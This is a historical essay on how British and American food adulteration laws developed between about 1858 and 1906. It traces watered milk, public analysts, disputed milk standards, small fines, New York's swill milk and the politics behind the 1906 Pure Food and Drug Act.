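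The analyst charged between 2s 6d and 10s 6d for a test. Milk cost about fourpence a quart in the better parts of London, so the lowest fee would have bought seven and a half quarts. Poor customers often bought a halfpenny's worth at a time, and the lowest fee would have covered sixty of those purchases. Atkins estimates that London milk at this time was about a quarter added water, so a customer lost roughly a penny on each quart. A conviction might have improved the milk for everyone who used the shop, but the customer who brought the case had to pay for the test alone. She might recover some of the money if she won, since the version of the bill described in the Lords added costs to the fine.

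If the test found water, she could take the analyst's certificate to the magistrates. Hansard shows that Scholefield intended the certificate to count as evidence unless contradicted. But she still had to prove one of two offences. The first was selling food the seller knew contained something injurious to health. The Cornhill Magazine expected that such knowledge would usually be impossible to prove.

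The second offence was selling an adulterated article "as pure or unadulterated". It did not require harm or mention the seller's knowledge. Parliament had strengthened the clause slightly from an earlier version, which covered only food "expressly warranted" as pure. But a milkman who filled a jug without comment could still argue that he had never claimed the milk was pure.

A grocer might have bought adulterated goods in good faith, so there was some reason to ask what the seller knew. The Cornhill Magazine argued that the seller's knowledge should affect the punishment but not the verdict.

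A dishonest trader had little to fear from the fine. Canales and Carbajal calculate that a dealer who bought milk at threepence a quart, added 10% water and sold it at fourpence raised his profit by 40%. If he sold 100 quarts a day, the extra profit would cover the maximum fine in about a month. A bill on wine licences before Parliament at the same time proposed a fine of £10 to £20 for adulterating wine, and loss of the licence for five years for a second offence.

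The one provision the Cornhill Magazine found useful let a customer complain directly to the magistrates, who could order an analysis by any skilled person, even in a district without an analyst. Otherwise it advised readers to protect themselves by insisting on a written guarantee with everything they bought and distrusting any food sold without one. It also suggested that they form an association to test food for its members for a small annual subscription and publish the results. It thought such an association would do much more good than the Act.

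### Seven analysts in twelve years

Atkins counts only seven public analysts appointed in the United Kingdom over the next twelve years, few of them active. That may be slightly low, since at least thirteen authorities seem to have appointed one at some time, but hundreds could have. London alone had 39 local districts. By March 1861 only the City of London and Clerkenwell had an analyst. Birmingham, where the campaign began, did not have one until February 1862. Liverpool resisted appointing one even after courts there fined several grocers £25 each for selling coffee that was a quarter chicory.

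The Cornhill Magazine had predicted this, because many members of London's parish councils were tradesmen. Saving money was another motive. Chelsea had already cut the salary of its medical officer, Dr Barclay, from £250 to £150. After the Act passed, its representatives proposed to cut another £50 and pay it back to him for analysing food and testing gas. He would also have kept the fees, which were unlikely to amount to much.

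The City of London made the most serious attempt in the capital to apply the Act. It appointed Henry Letheby, who had worked on *The Lancet*'s investigation, and at his suggestion let the poor have food tested free. By the end of 1860 customers had brought him one sample of milk, two of bread and one of mustard. In the next three months they brought three more, all bread. After eleven years he had received 57 samples, about five a year.

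Letheby found 26 of the 57 articles to be adulterated or of poor quality. This is weak evidence about food in the City in general, because customers chose what to bring. Some brought genuine goods at the suggestion of sellers who wanted to advertise the result.

Since free tests attracted so few people, the fee cannot have been the only obstacle. Customers still had to suspect a particular food, confront the shopkeeper and pursue the case. Letheby saw the difficulty and asked for an inspector to collect samples from the shops. The City's Commission of Sewers, which was responsible for public health there, refused.

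Dublin appointed Charles Cameron as public analyst in 1862, and he was the only analyst to secure many convictions under the Act. According to Atkins, Cameron's department took five times as many milk samples in the following decade as the rest of the United Kingdom combined. The Act did not provide for local authorities to collect samples, but it gave "any purchaser" the right to an analysis, so an official could presumably buy milk and have it tested. Dublin's customers therefore did not have to detect watered milk themselves or quarrel with a shopkeeper to whom they owed money.

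Cameron's convictions show that the Act could be used against dishonest traders when officials did the testing, but measuring how much Dublin's milk improved would require comparable samples from before 1862. Postgate still called the Act a great step forward in 1861, but in 1863 he began work on a bill to make analysts compulsory and require regular inspections. Parliament did not replace the system until 1872.

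## Official sampling and seller liability, 1872–1901

In 1872 the *British Medical Journal* examined the milk that dealers supplied to eight major London hospitals. According to Atkins, on average it had lost 63% of its fat and contained 23% added water. The chemist J. A. Wanklyn investigated 57 London workhouses, which housed the destitute, and found only two that received even the best skimmed milk. The guardians who ran the workhouses usually took the lowest bid, which was seldom enough to pay for whole milk. In Bermondsey they once accepted a bid less than half that of any other dealer.

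If hospitals, which bought in bulk and employed doctors, could not get unadulterated milk, a customer who bought a halfpenny's worth on credit had little chance of getting it. Parliament passed a second general law against adulteration in August 1872 and others in 1875, 1879 and 1899. These laws gave local officials the job of finding adulterated food, which the 1860 Act had left to customers. They also made sellers liable for adulteration they did not know about.

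### Inspectors start buying food

The 1872 Act raised the penalties and allowed officials to take samples. The Spectator, in *The Prevention of Food Adulteration* (1874), considered the sampling much more important than the higher penalties. Some of the earlier penalties had been severe enough, but enforcement had depended on customers.

The Medical Officer of Health for Clerkenwell recorded how that London district carried out the Act. In October 1872 its vestry, the elected parish council, decided to pay an analyst £100 a year without fees and made one of its sanitary inspectors responsible for food. Clerkenwell advertised jointly with two neighbouring districts, because three £100 salaries were more likely than one to attract a good chemist. In March 1873 they appointed Dr Redwood, professor of chemistry to the Pharmaceutical Society, and ratepayers now paid for the tests.

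Most places were slower, and The Spectator reported that only 26 of 171 boroughs in England and Wales had put the Act into force. Even so, retailers sent the government so many complaints that it decided to set up a select committee, the minister George Sclater-Booth told the Commons in April 1874 (Hansard).

The committee concluded that milk had "greatly improved in quality, wherever the Act has been enforced", but that this had involved some injustice to milk sellers. The Spectator summarised the report as saying that adulteration now cheated customers instead of poisoning them. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the committee heard mainly from traders, lawyers and experts, and traders had an interest in saying the problem was nearly over.

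Some of the traders' grievances were real. Inspectors prosecuted the shopkeeper even when the manufacturer was to blame. Analysts condemned green tea that Chinese producers had coloured with Prussian blue and other substances, although customs officers had admitted it for years without question. A mustard maker said some of his mixtures were better than pure mustard and cost 40% more, yet an analyst would have to condemn them and pass the pure mustard. The Spectator answered that sellers could call a mixture a mixture, and it proposed testing tea before it left customs.

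### Liability without knowledge

Atkins writes that the prosecution still had to prove deliberate intent under the 1872 Act. The retailers' complaints suggest that some magistrates did not apply this requirement very strictly. The meaning of "adulterated" was also open to argument. A much later *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for London, City of* describes "interminable arguments" between expert witnesses, especially over foods that sellers had customarily mixed.

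The *Sale of Food and Drugs Act, 1875*, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, replaced this offence with a new one. Nobody could sell, "to the prejudice of the purchaser", food that was not "of the nature, substance, and quality" the purchaser had asked for. The maximum fine was £20. The prosecutor did not have to show that the food was harmful or that the seller knew what was wrong with it. A milkman could no longer defend himself by saying that he had never claimed the milk was pure, because the test was what the customer had asked for.

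This was strict liability, with exceptions that the seller had to prove. He could sell a harmless mixture if he labelled it clearly and was not using it to add bulk or hide poor quality. He could also avoid liability if he had bought the food with a written warranty of its quality and had no reason to doubt it. Selling food made injurious to health was a more serious offence, with a fine of up to £50 and, for a repeat offence, up to six months' hard labour. The seller's knowledge still mattered for this offence, but he now had to prove that he did not know about the danger and could not reasonably have found out.

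The Act allowed local authorities to appoint an analyst and required them to do so only when the Local Government Board, the central department that supervised them, told them to, although it is often described as making analysts compulsory. The Board also had to approve each appointment, and nobody in the local food trade could be an analyst. Inspectors and police constables could buy samples at the authority's expense, and a shopkeeper who refused to sell to them risked a £10 fine. Any fine from an official prosecution went towards the cost of enforcement. Parliament also adopted the idea of testing tea at customs.

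Sellers soon argued that a sale to an inspector was not "to the prejudice of the purchaser", because an inspector who bought milk for analysis got exactly what he wanted. While an appeal court considered this argument, the vestry of St George, Hanover Square, delayed one prosecution over milk with 11 or 12% added water. According to the Medical Officer of Health for Hanover Square, the court decided that "the purchaser" meant the public in general, and the vestry then prosecuted the seller successfully. The *Sale of Food and Drugs Act Amendment Act, 1879*, also in the Irish Statute Book, explicitly ruled out the defence.

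Customers could still pay up to 10s 6d to have food tested, but few did. Private buyers brought only two of the 148 samples in that Hanover Square report, and five of the 112 in another report by the Medical Officer of Health for Hanover Square. The analyst found only one of these seven samples, some butter, to be adulterated, so the two reports would have included just one case if the parish had relied on its customers.

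### Milk sample No. 53

In September 1897 the vestry of St James's, Westminster, obtained a milk sample that its public analyst, James Edmunds, discussed in a pamphlet, *Report upon Milk Sample "No. 53"*. Under the 1875 Act, an officer who bought milk had to tell the seller immediately that the public analyst would test it, and offer to divide it into three parts. The seller could keep one sealed part, the officer kept another, and the analyst received the third, so each side could check the other's analysis.

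Edmunds received his part on 24 September and analysed it the next day. Genuine milk is mostly water, so chemists judged it by its solids, which they divided into fat and everything else. Edmunds certified that the sample contained added water, and the vestry ordered a prosecution. In October the seller sent his part to another analyst. The third part went to the Government Laboratory, whose chemists, long based at Somerset House in London, acted as referees in disputed cases. The Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster, published the results in a table.

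| | Edmunds, for the vestry | Seller's analyst | Government Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of analysis | 25 September | 22 October | 5 November |
| Fat | 2.69% | 3.14% | 2.67% |
| Other solids | 8.25% | 7.72% | 8.20% |
| Total solids | 10.94% | 10.86% | 10.87% |
| Added water, as certified | 12% | Not less than 9% | Not less than 3% |

The chemists almost agreed about the total solids. All three found added water, but their estimates of the amount differed by a factor of four, mainly because they had compared the sample with different kinds of milk. Edmunds used a good average milk with 12.5% solids. He rounded his result up to 11%, and 11 ÷ 12.5 is 88%, which left 12% for added water. The Government Laboratory compared the solids other than fat with 8.5%, the lowest level it would pass. Since 8.20 ÷ 8.5 is about 96.5%, it could be sure of only 3% added water. The seller's analyst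 used the same limit, but he had counted more of the solids as fat, so he found more water than the Government Laboratory.

The magistrate convicted the seller and fined him ten shillings. But the Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster, reported that the vestry had to pay its own costs because of the government's certificate. Edmunds complained that he had needed "laborious interrogation" by letter to find out which standard the laboratory had used.

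The High Court had already tried to prevent this kind of confusion in *Fortune v. Hanson*, decided in January 1896. The certificate in that case said only that some milk contained 5% added water. The judges, as quoted by the Medical Officer of Health for Westminster, held that this was merely the analyst's opinion. Milk naturally contains water and analysts used different standards, so the magistrate needed to know which standard the analyst had used.

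Each side's choice of standard made some sense. A sample that has clearly been watered probably began as ordinary milk, not as the poorest milk a cow could give, so Edmunds's 12% was the better estimate. The government's 3% was the minimum it could prove, which is a reasonable requirement in a criminal court. But a magistrate could easily mistake the 3% for a correction of the 12%.

### How poor could genuine milk be?

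Analysts had been arguing since the 1870s about what standard to apply to milk. Wanklyn condemned any milk with less than 12% total solids, and by this standard about 90% of the London samples he tested in 1871–72 were adulterated. He may have been too severe, since milk varies with the cow's breed and feed, the time of day and how recently the cow has calved. The 1874 committee thought some analysts' standards were too high and too rigid.

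In that year the analysts formed the Society of Public Analysts and agreed on their own limits. Milk had to contain at least 9% solids other than fat, later reduced to 8.5%, and at least 2.5% fat, later raised to 3%. Not all analysts followed these limits. The government chemists at Somerset House wanted to allow more for milk that was genuine but thin, such as milk from cows fed on brewers' grains. Their limit for fat was 2.5% until 1894, when they raised it to 2.7%, and they did not adopt 3% until 1899. Atkins reports that they disagreed with the public analysts in a quarter of the cases referred to them between 1875 and 1894.

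Courts referred only disputed cases, which would have included many borderline samples, so the error rate for all analyses was not necessarily a quarter. But a shopkeeper with a borderline sample had good reason to ask for a referral.

The age of the milk caused further disagreement. Disputed samples had often begun to decompose by the time they reached Somerset House, so the chemists there raised their figure for solids to make up for the loss. The Medical Officer of Health for Camberwell described a sample that the local analyst had certified as containing 8% added water. After five weeks, its solids other than fat had fallen only from 7.87% to 7.83%, but the Somerset House chemists still made an addition. For sample No. 53, the government's chemist first certified that he had made an addition, later wrote that he had made "practically" none, and finally said he had made none at all.

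The public analysts thought the low limits encouraged fraud, and some people in the dairy trade agreed. F. J. Lloyd, a consultant chemist to associations of dairy farmers and dairymen, which had no interest in exaggerating the problem, told a select committee in 1896 that Somerset House's standards had caused an "enormous amount of adulteration".

The data gradually improved. From 1881 the Aylesbury Dairy Company's chemists tested between 10,000 and 20,000 samples a year, but the company bought only from farms with good conditions, so its figures provided little information about milk from badly fed cows. In Dublin, Charles Cameron examined 100,000 samples over forty years and found that average total solids were between 13% and 15%. Neither set of results could settle how much the law should protect a farmer whose cows gave unusually thin milk.

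A penalty needs an agreed definition partly so that sellers know how to avoid it. Without one, a dairyman might sell the same milk legally in one district and illegally in the next. Individual analysts' rules could also be arbitrary. In *Report for the year 1899 made to the Vestry of Saint James*, the analyst for this Westminster vestry described milk with less than 12% solids as "poor" but certified it as watered only below 11.25%. He calculated the added water from a standard of 12.5% solids. A drop in solids from 11.3% to 11.2% therefore changed his finding from "poor" milk to milk with more than 10% added water.

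Magistrates faced the same problem. Few would convict if there was reasonable doubt, and two official chemists who disagreed could easily create it. MPs had asked in 1860 what "adulterated" meant. The difficulty they identified was real, and Parliament did not provide a way to settle it for milk until 1899.

### Central powers and a legal limit

An 1891 report found the law practically inoperative in 22 counties, 19 of the largest towns and two London districts. The Local Government Board sent out a circular, but many local authorities did little.

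The *Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1899* (Irish Statute Book) required every local authority to appoint an analyst and take samples. If an authority failed, the Local Government Board or the Board of Agriculture could send its own officer and recover the cost from the authority. The maximum fine was £20 for a first offence, £50 for a second and £100 after that. The court now had to grant either side's request for a referral to the government chemists. Except on some established designs, other printing on a label could no longer obscure the notice that a product was a mixture.

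The Act let the Board of Agriculture set limits for milk. A departmental committee recommended 12% total solids and 3.25% fat, according to the Medical Officer of Health for Strand District, London. The Board chose a lower standard. In June 1901 its president, Robert Hanbury, told the Commons that milk would have to contain 3% fat and 8.5% other solids (Hansard, 1901). Regulations setting these limits came into force in September.

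If milk fell below either limit, the court would presume that it was not genuine until the seller proved otherwise, for example by showing that the cows really had given such thin milk. Before the limits came in, the Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster objected that such a presumption made an accused man prove his innocence. The officer's report proposed banning the sale of milk with less than about 11.5% total solids. A ban would have been clearer, but it would have punished honest farmers whose cows gave thin milk. The presumption let them defend themselves, although the evidence might be expensive to collect.

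Under the new rule, any one of the three chemists' results for sample No. 53 would have raised the presumption, because all three found less than 8.5% solids other than fat. The court could have convicted the seller without deciding whether he had added 3% water or 12%.

### What the samples showed

Atkins writes that bread, beer and tea were "virtually free of adulteration" by the end of the 1880s. In the early 1850s, every loaf that *The Lancet* tested had contained alum. The Medical Officer of Health for the City of London reported that the share of food and drug samples found adulterated in England and Wales fell from 16.2% in 1877 to 8.2% in 1913. Other official figures give a starting rate of 19.2%, so the rate fell by roughly half or more.

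Milk improved more slowly. Outside London, the rate fell fastest between 1883–84 and 1885–86, by more than five percentage points. London's fastest fall came a decade later, at more than ten points between 1893–94 and 1897–98. London took 19 years longer than the rest of England and Wales to get below 12%, and the two rates did not meet until 1907–08, when the national figure was just over 10%. Atkins thinks London's street sellers were hard to supervise in such a large and anonymous city. Demand for milk there also exceeded supply in some seasons, particularly after poor hay harvests in the 1890s.

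The true rate of adulteration was probably higher than the recorded rate, because officials took nearly all the samples and shopkeepers cheated regular customers more than strangers. Inspectors tested the density of milk with a simple instrument and sent only suspicious samples to the analyst. This would have raised the proportion of bad samples among those analysed, but it let through milk that dealers had doctored to the right density. Analysts in different districts did not always use the same limits. The series begins in 1877, after at least some of the improvement had taken place.

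The mix of foods that officials tested also changed. Milk rose from just over 30% of all samples in 1877 to 47.5% in 1910. Since officials found more fraud in milk than in other foods, this would have pushed the overall rate up, so food in general may have improved more than the national figures suggest. Better detection could also hide real improvement. Atkins gives this as the likely reason why adulteration of milk outside London appeared to increase after 1894.

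There is a little evidence about what individual sellers did when inspectors came back. In one period, Hanover Square's analyst certified nine milk samples as adulterated, six of which officials had bought only "for information", without intending to prosecute. According to the district's Medical Officer of Health, officials also returned to some shops that had sold adulterated milk, this time intending to prosecute. Three of these second samples were genuine and a fourth was doubtful. Sellers may have improved because they feared prosecution, or they may have recognised the inspector.

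### Milk just above the limit

Dealers learned to cheat in ways that were harder to detect. One was "toning", which meant mixing whole milk with skimmed or condensed milk so that the mixture only just passed.

An invented example shows why toning with skimmed milk was so useful. Suppose a dealer's whole milk contains 4% fat and 9% other solids. If he adds water, both figures fall, and he reaches the limit of 8.5% other solids when one gallon in 18 is water. Skimmed milk has almost no fat but about as much of the other solids as whole milk, so adding it lowers only the fat. He can make one gallon in four skimmed milk before the fat drops to 3%.

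| Mixture | Fat | Other solids |
|---|---|---|
| Whole milk | 4% | 9% |
| 17 gallons of whole milk, 1 of water | 3.8% | 8.5% |
| 3 gallons of whole milk, 1 of skimmed | 3% | 9% |
| Legal limit from 1901 | 3% | 8.5% |

Selling the toned milk as whole milk was still an offence, but the milk would pass the analyst's test. The legal limit had protected customers from the worst milk while giving dealers a target. In 1908 the medical officer for Islington wrote that there was less detectable adulteration than ever, but he doubted that there was less adulteration overall. He thought dealers had switched from adding large quantities of water to adding skimmed milk.

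He may have been too pessimistic, because a quart of toned milk was at least more nourishing than a quart that was a quarter water. The figures from two other London districts, St Pancras and Lambeth, are also ambiguous. They show that missing cream became less of a problem in adulterated samples from about the mid-1890s, while the amount of added water hardly changed. Atkins nevertheless sees signs of toning in them.

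Dealers also added preservatives that a test of fat and solids would not detect. Boric acid, and later formalin, slowed the souring of milk on its journey to London. Over 40% of the milk samples one analyst examined between 1893 and 1898 contained boric acid. Preservatives made old milk seem fresh, and many contemporaries blamed them for diarrhoea in infants. A select committee recommended a ban in 1896, but the government did not act on it until 1912.

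### Warranties and small fines

A retailer who had a written warranty from his supplier could often avoid conviction. This defence was fair to an honest shopkeeper who had no laboratory, and it gave him a reason to demand good milk from his supplier. But large dairy companies could insist on a warranty much more easily than small shops could. The defence also meant that officials might prove that milk was adulterated and still fail to punish anyone.

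The 1899 Act tightened the rules by requiring a retailer to send the prosecutor a copy of the warranty within seven days of the summons and to name the supplier. The supplier could face a fine of up to £20 for a first false warranty. Fulham's *Annual report of the Medical Officer of Health for the year 1910* describes a case in which inspectors traced milk to its supplier in this way. Two samples from different shops had the same fault and came from the same wholesaler under identical warranties, so the authority summoned the wholesaler. The magistrate accepted that the milk already had the fault when it reached Paddington Station.

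Farmers and wholesalers were not always to blame, though. In Islington, 12% of milk samples taken on weekdays between 1896 and 1920 were adulterated, compared with 3.2% of those taken at railway stations. Most of the cheating there seems to have happened after the milk arrived in London.

Even sellers who had no warranty often faced little or no penalty. Authorities prosecuted 61% of the cases in which an analyst found adulteration in 1891–92, but 43% in 1913–14. The share of prosecutions that ended in a fine also fell, and the average fine was little more than £2. Some magistrates did not like to convict men of their own class. After a 1902 court case, a dealer could also avoid personal liability by forming a company, and avoid the fine entirely by dissolving the company.

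*Sale of Food and Drugs Acts*, a table of results from Westminster in about 1906, lists 806 milk samples bought by officials. The analyst found 119 adulterated and another 88 inferior, but the authority began only 56 prosecutions and won 35 convictions. In 26 cases there was a warranty or a disclosure to the customer. The fines came to £90, or about £2 11s for each conviction and 15s for each adulterated sample. At the 1875 Act's maximum fee of 10s 6d, analysing all the milk would have cost about £423, and the fines would have covered about a fifth of that.

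In 1807 the writer John Middleton estimated that London retailers made fourpence a gallon by skimming and watering their milk. At that rate, a dealer could cover a £2 fine (480 pence) by selling 120 gallons of adulterated milk. This is only an illustration, because the profit and the fine come from periods almost a century apart, and the amount also depends on how heavily the dealer adulterated the milk. In Canales and Carbajal's example, a dealer who added 10% water to 100 quarts a day would have earned back £2 in 12 days, so he would have profited from cheating unless a court fined him about 30 times a year.

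Officials knew the fines were too low. When a magistrate fined two Hanover Square milk sellers 10s and 15s, the public analyst called the amounts "ridiculously inadequate", and the Home Secretary took the matter up with the magistrate. Another seller in the parish paid 40s for milk with 26% added water, although it was his second conviction.

Adulteration fell even though the fines were low enough to leave it profitable. The time, legal fees and embarrassment of a summons may have hurt a shopkeeper more than the fine. Or other changes may have caused much of the decline that was later credited to the law.

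### Cheaper tea and larger dairies

Tea provides the best evidence for another cause. The Spectator pointed out in 1874 that tea had become cheaper, which removed much of the reason to adulterate it in Britain, where the practice had apparently almost died out already. The customs inspections that began under the 1875 Act may have helped with imported tea, but they came after much of the improvement. *Horse hardly nouvelle cuisine*, an article in the student magazine *The Manchester Historian*, also credits advances in food science and easier economic conditions. Better-off customers could afford to refuse the cheapest goods, though it is hard to say how many did.

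For milk, the main rival explanation is the growth of large dairy companies with reputations to protect. The Great Western and Metropolitan Dairies, the country's second-largest milk wholesaler, required its suppliers' milk to contain 3.5% fat, well above any official limit. S. W. Farmer, a Wiltshire producer, sold the Aylesbury company 1,500 gallons a day with at least 8.75% solids other than fat. Atkins argues that the higher price for good milk gave such farmers a profitable alternative to watering their milk.

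The companies mattered, but they cannot explain the whole pattern. Several of the best known sold their milk in London, where adulteration fell more slowly than elsewhere. Their efforts are also hard to separate from the law, because a company that was liable for bad milk even if it did not know about it had a reason to test what it bought. Rising incomes or falling prices would probably have reduced adulteration gradually across the country, but the rate outside London fell sharply in two years, just as enforcement was becoming more general.

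Atkins attributes the improvement in the 1870s partly to publicity about the new laws, and the improvement in the 1880s more to enforcement. He cites Salford as the leading example of a town where close supervision reduced fraud. But he found no clear relationship between adulteration and the size or type of town, and he did not test the competing explanations statistically. The 22 counties where the law was not enforced in 1891 might have provided a useful comparison, but their authorities had little reason to collect the necessary samples.

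## American milk and meat scandals, 1858–1906

In the 1850s many of the cows that supplied New York with milk lived in sheds beside the city's distilleries and ate swill, the wet grain left over from making whiskey. Reformers had published books against this "swill milk" since 1842, but it was cheap. According to Columbia University's *The Problem with Milk*, milk from the country cost 15 cents a quart in the 1840s and loose city milk cost 4 cents. A family that drank a quart a day would have paid about $40 a year more for country milk.

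### Frank Leslie and the distillery cows

In May 1858 Frank Leslie, who owned a popular illustrated newspaper, began a campaign against the trade. His artists drew the stables and their sick cows. *The Lancet* had mostly named shopkeepers, but Leslie went to where the milk came from and identified the businesses clearly enough that the distillery owners sued him. The police arrested him several times, but he eventually won every case, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Swill Milk* (2025).

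At least one stable closed almost immediately. The *Brooklyn Daily Times*, in an article reproduced by the Walt Whitman Archive, reported that drivers had taken the cows away from a stable on South Second Street while schoolboys jeered. The stable had opened in defiance of a local ordinance, so its owner had legal action to fear as well as bad publicity. The cows ended up on nearby common land, where the other milkmen objected to them.

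The newspaper also printed a letter from a defender of the trade. He said that swill was only a small part of the cows' feed and that Leslie might be helping a rival milk company, and he asked for an official committee to clear the milkmen's name. The editors, who opposed swill milk, had heard that cows crowded together indoors developed the same diseases whatever they ate. If so, a ban on swill alone would leave much of the problem in place. Another 1858 newspaper article in the Walt Whitman Archive accused Leslie of "simply trying to sell his paper" and predicted that nobody would put a stop to swill milk.

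New York's official inquiry went much as the letter-writer had hoped. The Roosevelt Island Historical Society's *Raw Milk and Bad Conditions, a Recipe for Death* (2025) describes how Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic political machine, put a notorious defender of the trade in charge. At the hearings, its representatives attacked the critics and claimed that swill milk was healthier for children than pure milk. The officials who judged Leslie's evidence were on the dairies' side, and the Board of Health exonerated the dairies.

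Public anger continued, and in 1862 the state passed a law against unwholesome milk, but enforcement seems to have been weak. *Swill Milk*, an article on a website about antique microscope slides, says that swill feeding continued, although the article is unreliable on the dates of later food laws. Better evidence comes from *People v. Cipperly*, a court case of the 1880s about a newer state law. That law again declared milk from cows fed on distillery waste unwholesome, which legislators probably would not have done if the practice had ended long before. Customers could not easily avoid the milk, because dealers painted names such as "Pure Country Milk" on their wagons.

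Watering also remained common. In December 1876 the city tried a milk dealer named Daniel Schrumpf, the first of about thirty under indictment. In his closing speech for the Board of Health, *The People vs. Daniel Schrumpf*, Prentice estimated that dealers added 100,000 quarts of water a day to 400,000 quarts of milk. He was the prosecutor and gave no detailed source, but if he was right, a fifth of what New Yorkers bought as milk was water.

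By then the city was able to convict sellers of watered milk. Its inspectors used a lactometer, a float that measures density, on a scale from 0 for water to 100 for the thinnest milk the Board would accept. Schrumpf's milk was 15 degrees below that minimum. Two police officers on the sanitary squad had each made 10,000 such tests. The judge dismissed the charge that Schrumpf had knowingly sold watered milk but told the jury that a breach of the ordinance was enough to convict, and they found him guilty. As in Britain in the same decade, official sampling and liability without proof of knowledge came well after the first exposure. Prentice attributed much of the fall in young children's share of all deaths, from 53% in 1867 to about 48% in 1875, to the Board's work on food. But that share also depends on how many adults die, and the city was improving its sanitation in other ways.

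Some buyers could pay for a safer brand. In April 1858, a month before Leslie's campaign, Gail Borden's company advertised in the *New-York Daily Tribune* that its condensed milk, diluted as directed, would make "better Milk than is generally sold in New York". Davis (2023), in *The Industrialization of Milk in America*, describes how Borden made farmers strain and cool their milk, posted inspectors at the factory door to reject bad deliveries, and let visitors look around. Distrust of city milk gave him a selling point but did not clean up the distillery stables. The Union army's purchases during the Civil War probably increased his sales more than that distrust did.

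### Preservatives, patent medicines and *The Jungle*

Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist of the US Department of Agriculture, wanted a national food law. From 1887 his Bureau of Chemistry published studies of adulteration, and in 1902 he began feeding preservatives to young male volunteers, whom newspapers called the "Poison Squad". They ate all their meals together while he increased their doses of borax, salicylic acid, formaldehyde and other preservatives.

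Scientists disputed many of Wiley's results, but formaldehyde soon disappeared as a food preservative and many consumers turned against other preserved foods. Wiley tested ingredients, so his findings affected every manufacturer that used them. He also stood to gain from any new law, since his own bureau would enforce it.

Congress had been considering such laws for years. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes how rival producers blocked one another. Makers of cottonseed oil, which other firms mixed into lard, stopped a bill in the House after it passed the Senate in 1892. Makers of two kinds of baking powder each feared a law that favoured the other. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted labels that would embarrass the sellers of cheaper blends. Patent medicine companies opposed any control of their remedies, and many newspapers depended on their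 advertising.

In October 1905, *Collier's* magazine began a series by Samuel Hopkins Adams on the alcohol, opiates and fraud in patent medicines. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about immigrant workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants, was serialised in a socialist newspaper before coming out as a book in late February 1906. Sinclair mainly wanted readers to care about the workers, but readers were more struck by his descriptions of potted chicken that contained no chicken, sour meat rubbed with soda to hide the smell, and mouldy sausage that packers sold in America after Europe had rejected it.

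Because a novel is poor evidence of conditions in a real factory, President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators, Charles Neill and James Reynolds, to Chicago. They confirmed much of what Sinclair had written about dirt and careless handling, but not his story that workers had fallen into vats and become lard. Roosevelt sent their report to Congress in June and signed both the Meat Inspection Act and the Pure Food and Drug Act on June 30.

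### Did the packers want inspection?

Accounts of the scandal often say that meat sales fell by half. That figure is hard to check, but packers complained of heavy losses, and exports of canned beef fell steeply over the following year. Some historians have argued that such losses made the packers want regulation. If so, buyer caution can lead to an enforceable standard by giving producers a reason to ask for one.

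In an invented example, a packer sells 1,000 tons of meat a year at a profit of $10 a ton, and government inspection would cost him $1 a ton. Before any scandal, inspection would reduce his profit from $10,000 to $9,000, so he opposes it. Then an exposé cuts his sales to 500 tons and his profit to $5,000. If a government stamp would bring sales back to 900 tons, he would make $8,100 after paying for inspection, so he now has reason to support it. Cleaning his plant without a stamp might not help much, because customers could not tell his meat from anyone else's.

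The historian Gabriel Kolko made the best-known version of this claim in 1963. According to *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era* (Law, 2024), Kolko held that the big Chicago packers were behind the 1906 Act because compulsory inspection would help their exports. The Meat Inspection Act of 1891 fits this argument quite well. It required inspection of cattle for export, and the large packers supported it because it helped them sell abroad. Cattle raisers also supported it because they wanted to answer claims that their animals were diseased, as did local butchers in the East, who hoped inspection would hurt the Chicago firms that were undercutting them.

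The events of 1906 fit less well. The packers first resisted the stronger inspection bill, then accepted a version under which taxpayers would pay for inspection and cans would not have to carry a date. Lost sales probably made them more willing to compromise, but reformers and the president had already put inspection on the agenda. The packers had more influence over the terms of inspection than over whether it was considered.

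Inspection may have benefited the public even if it also benefited the packers. Law points out that it could have raised small packers' costs more than large ones' and still made the meat market work better. He cites research by Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who found that the major packers had often sold diseased meat despite having large investments to protect. Reputation alone had therefore not kept them honest. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that eradicating Texas fever, a cattle disease, brought benefits worth 9 to 20 times the cost. This estimate supports federal control of animal disease in general, but it does not measure the 1906 Act's effect on meat.

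Sellers of swill milk had less reason than meatpackers to seek a government stamp. British importers could buy meat from other countries, but a poor family in New York could find no other milk at 4 cents a quart. As long as such customers kept buying, a distillery dairy with a ruined reputation could keep most of its trade.

### Testing the explanations on Senate votes

Law and Libecap tested three explanations for the Pure Food and Drug Act: that it protected consumers, that it helped some producers against their rivals, and that officials and journalists promoted it for their own benefit. They compared the Senate's March 1903 vote on whether to consider a similar bill with its 21 February 1906 vote to pass the bill that became law. For each vote, they estimated how the interests in a senator's home state affected his chance of voting yes, allowing for his party and his general views on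 economic policy.

| Interest in the senator's state | 1903 vote | 1906 vote |
|---|---|---|
| More patent medicine production | Less likely to vote yes | No clear effect |
| Blended whiskey | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Straight whiskey | More likely | More likely |
| More doctors per person | No clear effect | More likely (weak evidence) |
| Higher dues to the Women's Christian Temperance Union | No clear effect | More likely |
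| A large food manufacturer | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The temperance union, which campaigned against alcohol, serves as a proxy for organised consumers because it also lobbied for pure food and drugs. Law and Libecap conclude that all three explanations are partly true. Competing interests had produced a deadlock, and the press broke it by making opposition politically risky for senators. The lack of a clear effect for large food manufacturers counts against the idea that big business drove the Act, but this evidence is fairly weak because the measure records only whether a state had a food firm with more than $1 million of output, and nearly half did.

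The evidence for the press's influence is also less certain than the table suggests. The temperance union's estimated effect rose from 1.30 to 3.87, but both figures have wide margins of error. If the two votes are treated as independent, the increase is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The Senate passed the 1906 bill by 63 votes to 4, yet the data put the share voting yes at 71%, so the analysis seems to count absent senators as opponents. Some of its results may therefore reflect who turned up. The vote took place a few days before *The Jungle* appeared as a book and months before the Neill–Reynolds report, so it can show the effect of the *Collier's* articles but hardly that of the panic over meat. Law and Libecap did not analyse votes on the Meat Inspection Act.

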